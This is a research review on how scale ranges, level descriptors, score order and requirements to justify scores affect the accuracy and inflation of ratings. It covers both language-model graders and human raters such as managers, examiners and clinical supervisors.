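People and models agreed best on 0–5 and least on 0–10, but between these two scales the average gap between their scores differed by only 1.1% of the range. The lower agreement on 0–10 may also be due more to the people than to the models. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, while the six men agreed less. The men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, but the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805.

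The ranking of the scales also varies between collections. The 0–10 scale was the best of the three for chatbot replies and the 0–100 scale was the best for sentence similarity, though each collection contributed only 25 items. Chance also affects the results. When the researchers reran Gemini at four temperature settings, its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a larger spread than that between the three scales in the table.

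None of these figures shows whether the models were more generous or harsher than the people.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the direction of errors in a rating experiment separate from their correct-or-incorrect task. Ten newer models rated short sentences for sentiment (501 sentences) or toxicity (521). Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence, all on a 1–7 scale. The models used one of four scales, and the researchers converted their scores to the 1–7 range. Each row of the table averages 30 grader designs (ten models with three prompt lengths), in points on that range. "Bias" is the absolute value of a design's average error.

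| Scale given to the model | Bias, sentiment | Bias, toxicity | Error per sentence, sentiment | Error per sentence, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The two finer scales did slightly better than 1–7. Rounding can explain nearly all of the difference in error per sentence. The human reference is an average, such as 4.4, which a model limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot match. If a model's errors on the finer scales follow a bell curve, rounding its scores to whole points raises its expected error from about 0.33 to 0.40 for sentiment and from about 0.55 to 0.60 for toxicity, close to the 0.41 and 0.61 in the table. The finer scales probably let the models report the same judgements more exactly.

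The two experiments therefore don't conflict. The only range they share is 0–100, which did well in both. It was a close second of three for Li, Zhao and colleagues, and roughly level with 0–1 at the top for Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who did not test 0–5 or 0–10. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removes the disadvantage that 1–7 had when limited to whole numbers. They also had people rate again on each scale, so their results include changes in human behaviour, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff held the human scores fixed. Neither experiment gives a strong reason to prefer 0–5 to 0–100 for a grader that may use fractions.

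The scale can matter more when choosing between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best sentiment raters on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. The choice of scale could therefore change which model ranks first, even though all the models were close to the human average.

### A zero in the wrong place

The −3 to 3 scale is the one clear case of a range inflating scores. It raised toxicity ratings by an average of 0.31 points, about 5% of the range. The mean bias equals the mean absolute bias, so nearly all 30 designs produced ratings that were too high. The largest bias was 0.76 points.

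Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the zero on the −3 to 3 scale biases toxicity scores. Toxicity runs from none to a great deal, so 0 looks like the natural score for a harmless sentence, but on this scale "not toxic" is −3. A 0 converts to a 4 on the 1–7 scale, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". Sentiment does have a neutral middle, and its scores were no more biased on the −3 to 3 scale than on the 1–7 scale. Longer prompts, which described what each number meant, reduced the problem.

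A rubric for essays could have the same fault. If −2 means "no evidence" and 0 means "some evidence", a grader that writes 0 for an essay without evidence has given it half marks.

### Behaviourally anchored scales for people

Personnel psychologists tried long ago to fix the meaning of each number with words. Smith and Kendall (1963), in *Retranslation of Expectations*, developed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales. They built theirs with head nurses, for rating other nurses, in roughly these steps:

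1. Groups of nurses named the qualities that matter in the job and described high, acceptable and low performance on each.
2. They wrote examples of behaviour to illustrate each quality.
3. Other nurses received the examples without their labels and decided which quality each one illustrated. Smith and Kendall dropped examples on which these nurses disagreed. This is the "retranslation" of the title, which works like translating a text back into its original language to check it.
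4. Further judges gave each remaining example a score. Examples with widely differing scores were dropped too.
5. The survivors went beside a vertical scale at the height of their average score.

A low anchor on such a scale might read "would leave a worried patient's question unanswered". The rater marks the point that matches how they expect the nurse to behave, and can note incidents that support the choice.

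Describing each level by a concrete behaviour should reduce leniency for two reasons. The rater has to predict that behaviour instead of choosing a flattering word such as "excellent". Clearer levels should also reduce uncertainty, and therefore inflation if uncertainty increases it, as it does in Golman and Bhatia's model.

Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) reviewed the research and found little evidence that the new scales were less prone to leniency than simpler ones. Landy and Farr (1980), in *Performance Rating*, concluded that decades of work on rating formats had brought little improvement, and called for a halt to such research. McNeal counts scale format among several remedies that have had mixed success.

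The null result should be interpreted cautiously because, as McNeal points out, researchers have measured leniency in several ways that rest on very different assumptions. Many comparisons of formats also lacked a benchmark, so a lower average score does not necessarily mean less leniency.

Anchors might also fail to curb inflation because a manager who knows what a 6 means can still give one to secure someone's raise. Jawahar and Williams found that pay decisions barely raised ratings on anchored scales, which hints that anchors do help, but the finding rests on two studies. On balance, anchors seem more likely to make raters mean the same thing by a number than to lower the average.

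### Level descriptors for model graders

Descriptors might work better for language models, which have no employees to protect. In the toxicity experiment, the longest prompts described every level. Error per sentence fell from 0.68 points with the shortest prompts to 0.50 with the longest, and bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12. Most of the drop in bias came from the −3 to 3 scale; on the other three scales together, bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. For sentiment, the longer prompts made almost no difference. The longer prompts also contained examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the descriptors.

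The wording of a descriptor can create a bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff told their human raters that a 7 for toxicity "would likely be considered offensive by many people or constitute hate speech". The medium-length prompt for models reserved 7 for explicit hate speech, dehumanisation or a direct attack. A sentence that many people find offensive but that attacks nobody could therefore get a 7 from a person and a lower score from a model that followed its rubric perfectly, which would make the model look severe.

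### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

A model may not use every level of a scale, even when the prompt describes each one. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score the Clock Drawing Test, a short screening test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock that shows ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set contained 597 drawings, about a hundred for each score, and the prompt defined all six levels.

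GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly. Some error toward the middle is inevitable at the ends of a scale, because a drawing worth 0 can only be scored too high. But 34.0% of GPT-5's scores erred toward the middle, compared with 25.6% for an image classifier trained on such drawings.

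Zhang and colleagues read this as a reluctance to give extreme scores. That explanation fits the low end of the scale well. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings worth 0 and to only two of those worth 1, so it could tell them apart, but its threshold for a 0 was too low. The explanation fits the high end less well. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings worth 5 and to 26 of those worth 4, whereas a grader that was only reluctant to give top marks would still give most of them to the best drawings. GPT-5 apparently could not infer from the descriptors where people draw the line between 4 and 5. When the prompt also included scored drawings, it gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings worth 5, up from 22%.

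Zhang and colleagues removed all clinical language from the prompt to test whether the medical setting had made the models cautious. The share of 5s that GPT-5 recognised then fell further, to 5%.

How much the compression matters depends on the cutscore. In this study, a score of 3 or less counted as a sign of impairment, so moving a drawing from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 4 doesn't change the result, although it would distort a record of how a patient's drawings change over time. The damaging errors were scores below 4 for drawings worth 4 or 5. GPT-5 made this error on 19% of those drawings and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 72%. Gemini's harsh scoring near the cutscore was a much bigger problem than its avoidance of extreme scores.

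### More levels and fractional scores

More levels allow finer distinctions but give the grader more ways to be wrong. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers under schemes with two, three and five labels. Accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

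The five labels included "correct", "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". These are kinds of answer rather than points on a scale, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a ten-point scale is harder than a five-point one. The model often labelled irrelevant answers partially correct, a form of leniency that a right-or-wrong scheme hides because it counts both labels as wrong. If partially correct answers earn half a mark, the same error inflates the score.

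Allowing fractional scores is a less drastic way to make a scale finer. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested this on research quality, which British assessors rate from 1\* (nationally recognised) to 4\* (world-leading). Gemma 3 27B scored 2,780 health and life science articles from their titles and abstracts, using 58 differently worded prompts. One person gave the reference scores, nearly always in whole stars.

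When the model scored in whole numbers, it used very little of the scale. The table compares one such run with a run whose prompt listed half-stars.

| Score | Whole stars only | Half-stars listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2\* | 102 | 232 |
| 2.5\* | – | 916 |
| 3\* | 2,643 | 1,620 |
| 3.5\* | – | 12 |
| 4\* | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 2.98 | 2.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Allowing half-stars widened the spread of scores by about half and lowered the average by 0.22 stars. With only whole stars available, the model seems to have rounded many articles up to 3\* that it would otherwise have scored slightly lower. Prompts that allowed any fraction of a star produced 14 to 18 different scores. Rank correlations with the reference tended to be higher when the prompt allowed fractions, though sometimes only slightly. The study evaluated only the ranking, so it is unknown whether the lower average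 was more accurate.

The same study also tested prompts that asked for the lowest plausible score, since models tend to avoid low ones. Scores fell, but they ranked the articles less accurately than scores from comparable prompts. In about 1.6 million requests, the model never gave the lowest score, 1\*, under any wording, although about 1% of the articles had that reference score.

These preferences do not hold for every model. The prompts that worked best for Gemma were almost the worst for a small ChatGPT model, and the wording made little difference to Qwen3 32B or DeepSeek R1 32B.

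### The order and the labels of the scores

Most rubrics list the scores from lowest to highest and label them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Li, Dou and colleagues changed one of these conventions at a time and kept the level descriptors the same. The table shows the share of scores that changed on their largest collection, 2,780 answers written by language models.

| Model grader | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters E to A | Roman numerals |
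|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% |

These figures also include any variation that a second run of the same prompt would have shown. Most changes were by a single level and went in both directions, so the overall distribution of scores moved little for every model except Qwen3-8B, the smallest. The layout could easily raise or lower an individual student's score by a point while the class average barely changed.

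Ranking changed only slightly. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584 on this collection, and letters helped DeepSeek-V3 by a similar amount on another. Roman numerals tended to help GPT-4o and hurt the Qwen models. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional but orderly formats on this basis. The gains are so small and so dependent on the model that a conventional rubric seems just as defensible. (They also varied the score attached to a reference answer, which had larger effects and belongs with scored examples.)

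To find out why order matters, Xu and colleagues treated a rubric as a multiple-choice question. They gave six open models the same five-level rubric in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. A model that chose only by the descriptors would pick each position 20% of the time, regardless of the quality of the work. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B's choices were spread nearly evenly across positions.

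When scores are listed from 1 to 5, a bias toward the last position should inflate scores, and a bias toward the first should lower them. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 would reverse both effects. This follows from the design, but Xu and colleagues report how often models chose each position, not how much the average score changed.

Changing the number of levels does not remove the position preference. For most of the models, the preference was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma 3 27B's bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time, so yes/no criteria are also subject to this bias.

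The order of scores most visibly affects which answer ranks first. For each prompt in three of their collections, Xu and colleagues ranked four competing answers by their average score over the ten orders, and again by their average over ten readings in the usual order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of the prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for any position, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may account for some of them. A model that reads the scores in the same order ten times gives an answer nearly the same whole number each time, so several of the four answers will often share the top score, and averaging over different orders separates them.

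Telling the models to ignore the order had almost no effect, and writing the levels as running prose made the preference about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, weakened it by a third. Averaging scores over several orders cancels out the preference, and random orders are good enough, as they are for criteria. For the models that benefited, using three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement in correlation with human scores that using ten did, while repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement.

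## Requiring human graders to justify their ratings

Schools and employers often try to prevent inflated scores by making graders explain their scores. Psychologists use the term *accountability* for the expectation of having to explain a judgement.

Graders can be required to justify their ratings in several ways, which affect scores differently. An exam board may want a written reason for every score, while an employer may want one only for unusually high or low ratings. A head of department may go through the scores with the grader, or the grader may have to explain a score face to face to the person who received it.

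### What the audience wants to hear

The psychologist Philip Tetlock argues that the effect of accountability depends on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position. People who haven't taken a position tend to adopt the audience's view if they know it, since agreeing saves effort. If they don't know it, they try to anticipate objections, so they consider more sides of the question. People who have already taken a position mostly look for reasons why they were right, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering.

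Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this on 325 people, who gave their opinions on four political issues such as capital punishment. Some expected to remain anonymous, while the others expected to justify their opinions to another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown politics. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after giving their opinions. Two scorers rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 (one side only) to 7 (many perspectives, closely connected). The opinions were also on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more liberal.

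| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions thought most carefully when they did not know the listener's views. When they knew the listener's views, their opinions moved towards them. People who gave their opinions first didn't move significantly, but the thoughts they wrote afterwards were more one-sided if they expected to defend their opinions.

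This suggests that asking for the score before the reason will lead many graders to bolster scores they have already given. Asking for the reason first should encourage more careful thought, but it also gives graders time to work out what the reader wants. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform without much thinking, but they found conformity only among those who had written their thoughts first.

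Graders also need to know that they must justify their ratings before they read the work. *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy* (Fredholm, 1998) describes an earlier experiment by Tetlock in which people read the evidence from a murder trial. The order of the evidence influenced judgements of guilt among people who did not expect to explain their judgements and among those who learned only after reading that they would have to. It did not influence the judgements of people who knew beforehand.

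Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, gives examples in which people held accountable made better-calibrated probability estimates and took contrary evidence more seriously, but also put more money into failing projects and paid more attention to details of little relevance. Tetlock said in an interview excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

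Pressure can also change scores without making anyone better at judging. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three analysts who are equally good at recognising signs of a secret nuclear programme but need different amounts of evidence before they raise the alarm. The analyst who needs the least evidence misses the fewest programmes but raises the most false alarms. Similarly, an examiner who fears having to defend a pass may fail more good scripts as well as more bad ones.

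### A written reason for every score

The best-known experiment on accountability in performance ratings supports both halves of Tetlock's theory. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates played managers. In two sessions over two weeks, they worked through simulated office paperwork and watched video scenes of four subordinates. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes, which gave them a benchmark for the ratings. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately than the others. According to Fredholm, they also paid more attention and took more and better notes.

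Some students also heard one criticism of past ratings: that they were too low, too high to show who was better, or consistently lower for women than for men. The others heard nothing about past ratings. Among students who heard that past ratings were too low, those who had to justify their ratings gave higher ones than those who did not. Fredholm reports that students who had to justify their ratings generally followed the hint they received, except the one about women, perhaps because ratings that followed it were hard to justify. The most accurate ratings came from students who had to justify them but had no hint of what anyone wanted.

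Requiring graders to give a written reason for every score can raise or lower the average. It makes them more careful, but also more responsive to what they think the person reading their reasons wants. A department that asks for written reasons just after complaining about harsh marking will probably get higher marks.

Without such a hint, accountability may correct errors in both directions. In *Obliterating rating distortions* (Ikramullah, Khalil and colleagues, 2022), 110 undergraduates rated videos of one good and one poor performer, and ten senior managers supplied benchmark ratings. Students who were held accountable did not inflate the poor performer's ratings or deflate the good performer's.

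People who grade their own work have a reason to be generous. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002), American students wrote a one-page essay on whether the United States should explore another planet, then graded it themselves on five criteria, such as clarity and logic. Some expected to defend every grade to a named person. In the third experiment, another group had to justify their grades in writing, but anonymously. The table shows the average grade the students gave themselves.

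| Experiment | Top of scale | No justification | Justification, student identifiable | Written justification, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (77 students) | 9 | 6.82 | 6.31 | – |
| 2 (82 students) | 11 | 9.43 | 7.71 | – |
| 3 (150 students) | 11 | 8.27 | 7.21 | 7.94 |

Having to defend the grades lowered them in all three experiments, but giving written reasons anonymously made no significant difference. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that people lower their grades when someone can trace the grades to them, because they then expect to be judged and think more about their weaknesses. The difference between writing and talking may also have mattered, since the anonymous students wrote their justifications, whereas students in the first two experiments expected a conversation.

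Nobody else graded the essays, so it is unclear whether the lower grades were more accurate. Students who grade themselves also have to worry about seeming boastful, unlike an examiner marking a stranger's essay. Still, the results suggest that a comment box has little effect if graders believe nobody will trace the comments to them.

### Explaining scores to a supervisor

Having a supervisor check ratings seems to improve their accuracy more reliably than it lowers their average. Fredholm had about 120 female students watch a 15-minute lecture by a teaching assistant and rate it on a seven-point scale. Twelve graduate students in industrial psychology had set the benchmark for accuracy. All the students expected to explain their ratings to the assistant face to face. Some expected only that meeting, others also expected a faculty member to review their ratings, and the rest also expected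 to defend their ratings to the faculty member in a second meeting.

The measure of error in the average rating was 1.14 for students with no supervisor, 0.77 for those who expected a review and 0.78 for those who expected a meeting. Students who expected either kind of check also remembered the lecture better. Expecting a check did not significantly affect leniency. The purpose of the ratings did affect the average, as in the research on pay and promotion. Ratings were 0.70 points too high when the assistant's job assignment depended on them and 0.26 points too low when they served only as feedback.

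A paper review therefore helped about as much as a meeting, and reviews are cheaper. When the ratings served only as feedback, the meeting may even have done some harm, since the error was larger with a meeting than with a review. Fredholm suspects that these students were preoccupied with the supervisor and tried to guess what she or he wanted.

Supervisors can also push ratings down. In Corrigan's *The social context of accountability* (1994), 191 female students rated an interviewer's performance, and half learned that the supervisor had rated it poorly. Students who knew this and expected to be held accountable gave lower ratings, and their average ratings were less accurate. Accountable students who did not know the supervisor's view did not show the more complex thinking that Tetlock's theory predicts. Fredholm suggests that the pressure on them was weak, because the "supervisor" taught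 a class of 1,200 and nobody had said that ratings would be challenged.

Together with Mero and Motowidlo's results, this means that the average rating can rise or fall, depending on what the supervisor seems to want. An examinations officer who complains about grade inflation and then asks markers to justify their marks will probably get lower marks, but the drop alone would not show that the marks had become more accurate.

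### Explaining a score to the person who received it

Raters usually know what the person they are rating wants. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009), a meta-analysis, found that employees in Western samples rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors did. A manager who has to explain a rating to an employee is therefore usually talking to someone who expects a higher one.

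Tetlock's theory predicts inflation here, and two experiments that Fredholm describes found it. In 1990 Klimoski and Inks had people rate a subordinate while expecting to give feedback face to face, to give it in writing, or to have no contact. Those who expected a meeting gave significantly higher ratings than those who expected no contact. Some also saw the subordinate's self-assessment, and they gave higher ratings when it was high and lower ratings when it was low. In 1974 Fisher found that raters who had to answer to their subordinates were more lenient towards poor performers but did not distort the ratings of good ones. Requiring raters to justify their ratings face to face may therefore raise the lowest scores and narrow the range of scores.

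All of Fredholm's students expected to meet the teaching assistant, yet those who rated only for feedback were slightly harsher than the benchmark. She had no comparison group without a meeting, so the meeting may still have raised their ratings.

Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal studied a financial services firm in a year when managers could not see employees' self-ratings before giving their own, and found that the managers' ratings fell. A software glitch in 2016 had hidden the self-ratings, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary. The drop is consistent with the idea that managers give employees some of what they ask for. But the first number a rater sees can also influence the rating without any social pressure. The glitch removed both influences at once, so the drop alone doesn't show which one had affected the ratings.

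*The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings* (Harari and Rudolph, 2017) is a meta-analysis. Any average across accountability experiments needs careful interpretation, because raters who know what their audience wants raise their ratings in some experiments and lower them in others.

### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Most of the experiments on ratings used students who would never work with the people they rated. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) argue in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that laboratory researchers also usually hide what the audience regards as a good procedure, and that this uncertainty makes people think carefully. In a real organisation, everyone knows what a respectable justification looks like, so employees may just learn to produce one.

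Small changes in wording matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", and a request to justify one's views with a request to help the listener understand them. People have tended to show better judgement in experiments that required them to explain how they reached a decision than in experiments that held them accountable only for the result. But the people who explained their methods usually got a respectful interview, while the others often just got a bonus for accuracy, so respect may account for some of the improvement.

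Research with professionals supports these doubts. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which 3,266 managers at a company rated 17,149 employees. It found no evidence that making managers accountable narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. Similar wording did change decisions in an online experiment, so the wording was capable of having an effect. The field experiment examined gaps between groups and does not settle whether accountability changes the average rating. But it is a good reason not to assume that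 a gain in accuracy among students will also appear in a workplace.

### When only some scores need a reason

Many institutions ask for reasons only when a mark is low, which arguably makes high marks easier to give. Kusterer and Sliwka's squared-error cost can be used to calculate the size of this effect.

Let $m$ be the score the grader believes is right and $t$ the lowest score that needs no reason. Writing a reason costs the grader $k$ in effort and unpleasantness. Giving a score that is $d$ marks wrong costs $\frac{c}{2}d^2$. For work that deserves less than $t$, the grader can give $m$ and pay $k$, or give $t$ and pay $\frac{c}{2}(t-m)^2$. Giving $t$ is cheaper whenever

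$$t - m < \sqrt{\frac{2k}{c}}$$

Suppose a grader dislikes writing a reason as much as misgrading a 20-mark essay by two marks. The table shows what this grader would do under three rules.

| Score the grader believes is right | Reason for every score | Reason only below 10 | Reason below 10 or above 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 17 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
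| Average | 11 | 11.25 | 11 |

Requiring reasons only for low marks inflates the average slightly, and all of the inflation falls on essays that deserve a mark just below the threshold for giving a reason. If that threshold is also the pass mark, the inflation does the most harm because it can turn fails into passes. Requiring reasons for both low and high marks compresses the scores, and the average may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many essays lie near each threshold. Requiring a reason for every score doesn't distort the grader's choice as long as all reasons take the same effort.

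No experiment seems to have tested this by giving graders the same scripts under these different rules. Such an experiment would be easy to run, especially with scripts that already have agreed scores. For now the argument rests on whether low marks are harder for graders to give than high ones, and there is good evidence from clinical training that they are.

### Failing students in clinical training

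Clinical supervisors often work alongside the trainees they assess. Passing a trainee who should have failed is common enough in medicine and nursing to have a name, "failure to fail". Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, surveyed supervisors of trainee dermatologists in Australia, and 61 of the 135 eligible replied. Six of the 48 who answered the question admitted to passing someone who should have failed in the previous year, and eight of 45 admitted to inflating a score.

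The supervisors also rated how uncomfortable various tasks made them, from 1 (no discomfort) to 5 (high discomfort).

| Task | Average discomfort |
|---|---|
| Feedback session with a trainee who is doing well | 1.21 |
| Giving a satisfactory rating for satisfactory work | 1.52 |
| Having a trainee demand a justification during feedback | 2.84 |
| Feedback session with a trainee who is doing poorly | 3.30 |
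| Warning a trainee about possible removal from the programme | 3.71 |

In the model, $k$ is much larger for a low mark. Requiring a reason for every score would still leave low marks harder to give than high ones, because trainees rarely dispute praise. The six supervisors who admitted passing someone who should have failed had an average discomfort score of 3.38, compared with 2.35 for the others. Six people is a very small sample, and the survey can't show whether discomfort caused the undeserved passes.

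Paperwork adds to the burden of failing a trainee. Scarff and colleagues note that supervisors may hesitate to fail a trainee if they don't know what to document, or if they expect to have to write a remediation plan or defend the result. *Assessors' Perspectives on the Failure to Fail Underperforming Nursing Students* (Taylor and Hambridge, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, nine of which described assessors struggling with the assessment process, its documentation or the definition of competence. The review recommends protected time for assessments and their paperwork, which would lower $k$.

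In one survey from that review, of 149 Australian assessors, 12% had passed underperforming first-year students, 4.7% had passed underperforming second-years and 1.3% had passed underperforming final-years. This decline also fits the calculation, because a wrong pass does more damage when the student is about to become a nurse, so $c$ is larger and assessors would give fewer students the benefit of the doubt. The weakest students may also have left before their final year, which would produce the same pattern.

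Confrontation and paperwork only partly explain why assessors pass underperforming trainees. Scarff and colleagues cite a study of a simulated trainee whose performance experts considered clearly unsatisfactory. The assessors did not know the trainee or have to deliver the result in person, yet 17.7% of them did not fail the performance. Some may have misjudged it, and others may have been lenient out of habit. In *Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students*, a survey of 33 teachers in Pakistan, the reasons for undeserved passes included institutional uncertainty (39.4%), social pressure (27.3%) and pity (12.1%).

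Graders don't always write what they think, which makes their comments a less useful check on scores. Scarff and colleagues asked supervisors who had recently given negative feedback how they had delivered it. Eighteen of 22 had tried to make the trainee feel better by emphasising the positive, which is ordinary tact. But five of 23 had not pointed out all the weaknesses, and two of 22 had made the feedback or rating less negative. The results exclude supervisors who had avoided negative feedback altogether, because only those who had given some were asked these questions.

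The same reluctance can therefore soften both the comment and the score, so a kind comment is weak evidence that a pass was deserved. A comment that describes serious faults in work that passed is more informative. The grader evidently saw the faults and passed the work anyway, so someone should read it again.

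## Written reasons from model graders

It matters whether a prompt asks a model grader for the score before or after the reasons. A language model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the score comes first and the model then finds a problem while writing the reasons, it normally can't go back and change the score, as a human grader could.

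### What the order changes

Let $x$ be everything in the prompt, including the rubric and the work, $r$ the written reasons and $s$ the score. The probability of the whole response is a product of two parts, which depend on the order:

$$\text{score-first: } P(s \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, s) \qquad\quad \text{reason-first: } P(r \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, r)$$

When a model gives the score first, the score depends only on the prompt. The reasons come after it, so a model that has just given 9 out of 10 to an essay that lacks evidence will probably go on to praise the essay. When the model gives its reasons first, a fault it mentions can still lower the score.

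Writing reasons before the score can raise or lower the average score. Suppose a model gives an essay 8 out of 10 when it writes no reasons. When it writes reasons first, it has a 60% chance of mentioning a missing source and then giving 6, and otherwise it still gives 8. The average falls to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8. A model that tends to begin with compliments might instead raise its score to 9.

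Reason-first responses can also contain rationalisation, meaning reasons written to fit a score reached on other grounds. The prompt may make one score very likely before the model writes anything, and the model may then write reasons to support that score.

Many newer models also generate long reasoning before their visible answer. Providers often hide this reasoning, and a grading program usually discards it. Users can often control how much the model generates through a setting called reasoning effort. A score at the start of the visible answer may still come after a lot of hidden reasoning, so it probably matters less whether the prompt asks for the score or the reasons first. Experiments on visible reasons therefore test something different from experiments on reasoning effort.

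### An early test of the order

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested the order on four OpenAI models that predate hidden reasoning. The models scored 25 sets of four to six dialogues written by a language model. Each set had at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. The scale ran from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems, so higher scores were harsher. Each model scored every set ten times with each prompt.

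One version of the prompt asked for "the issues and your reasons for the rating", and the other asked only for reasons. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Prompt asked for | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-0613 | issues and reasons | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | reasons | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4-0613 | issues and reasons | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
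| GPT-4-1106 | issues and reasons | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4-1106 | reasons | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

GPT-4-0613 graded about two points more harshly, nearly a quarter of the scale's range, when it wrote its reasons before the score, although the reasons themselves were similar in both orders. The later version, GPT-4-1106, graded slightly more leniently when the reasons came first.

Asking a model for "issues" encourages it to look for faults, which could explain some of the harshness. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5-1106 became two points harsher with the neutral wording.

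The prompt's other instructions seem to have mattered too. The models had to count the number of issues more heavily than their impact, and not let good aspects average out a serious weakness. When Chen and colleagues removed these rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between the prompts shrank. Perhaps writing the reasons first helped the models apply the rules, and the scores became harsher because the rules were strict. If so, reasons written under generous rules might raise scores.

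Asking a model for reasons can change its score even when the reasons come after the score. In four of the five rows, the score-first prompt gave harsher scores than the prompt that asked for no reasons, by up to a full point. People also rate differently when they expect to justify a rating, but for a model the change in the prompt is enough to explain the difference. Comparing "no reasons" with "reasons first" therefore mixes the effect of asking for reasons with the effect of their order. Only a comparison of the last two columns isolates the effect of order.

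Chen and colleagues deliberately did not compare the scores with human ones. Every set had a known problem, so an average near 3 looks lenient, but there was no agreed standard for how severe the problems were. The experiment shows that order could change scores substantially in some 2023 models, but not which order produced more accurate scores.

### Hidden reasoning and average scores

Newer experiments rarely report average scores. Most ask the grader to choose the better of two answers, and a grader that overrates both answers equally will still choose correctly.

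Habibullah and colleagues are an exception, because they ran graders with hidden reasoning on and off and compared both sets of scores with human marks. On the computer vision exam, hidden reasoning cut Gemini Flash-Lite's severity from 1.78 points out of 35 to 0.15, and its average error per student from 3.34 points to 2.05. Reasoning made this grader more generous, whereas the reasons in the dialogue experiment made most of the models harsher. Gemini 3 Flash was much more accurate to begin with, and its average error on 100 students rose slightly with hidden reasoning, from 1.23 to 1.39 points.

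These results fit the idea that reasoning corrects a weak grader's errors in either direction. They are some evidence against the idea that more reasoning always leads a grader to find more faults and deduct more marks. But only Flash-Lite's result bears on the direction, and it comes from one model on one exam.

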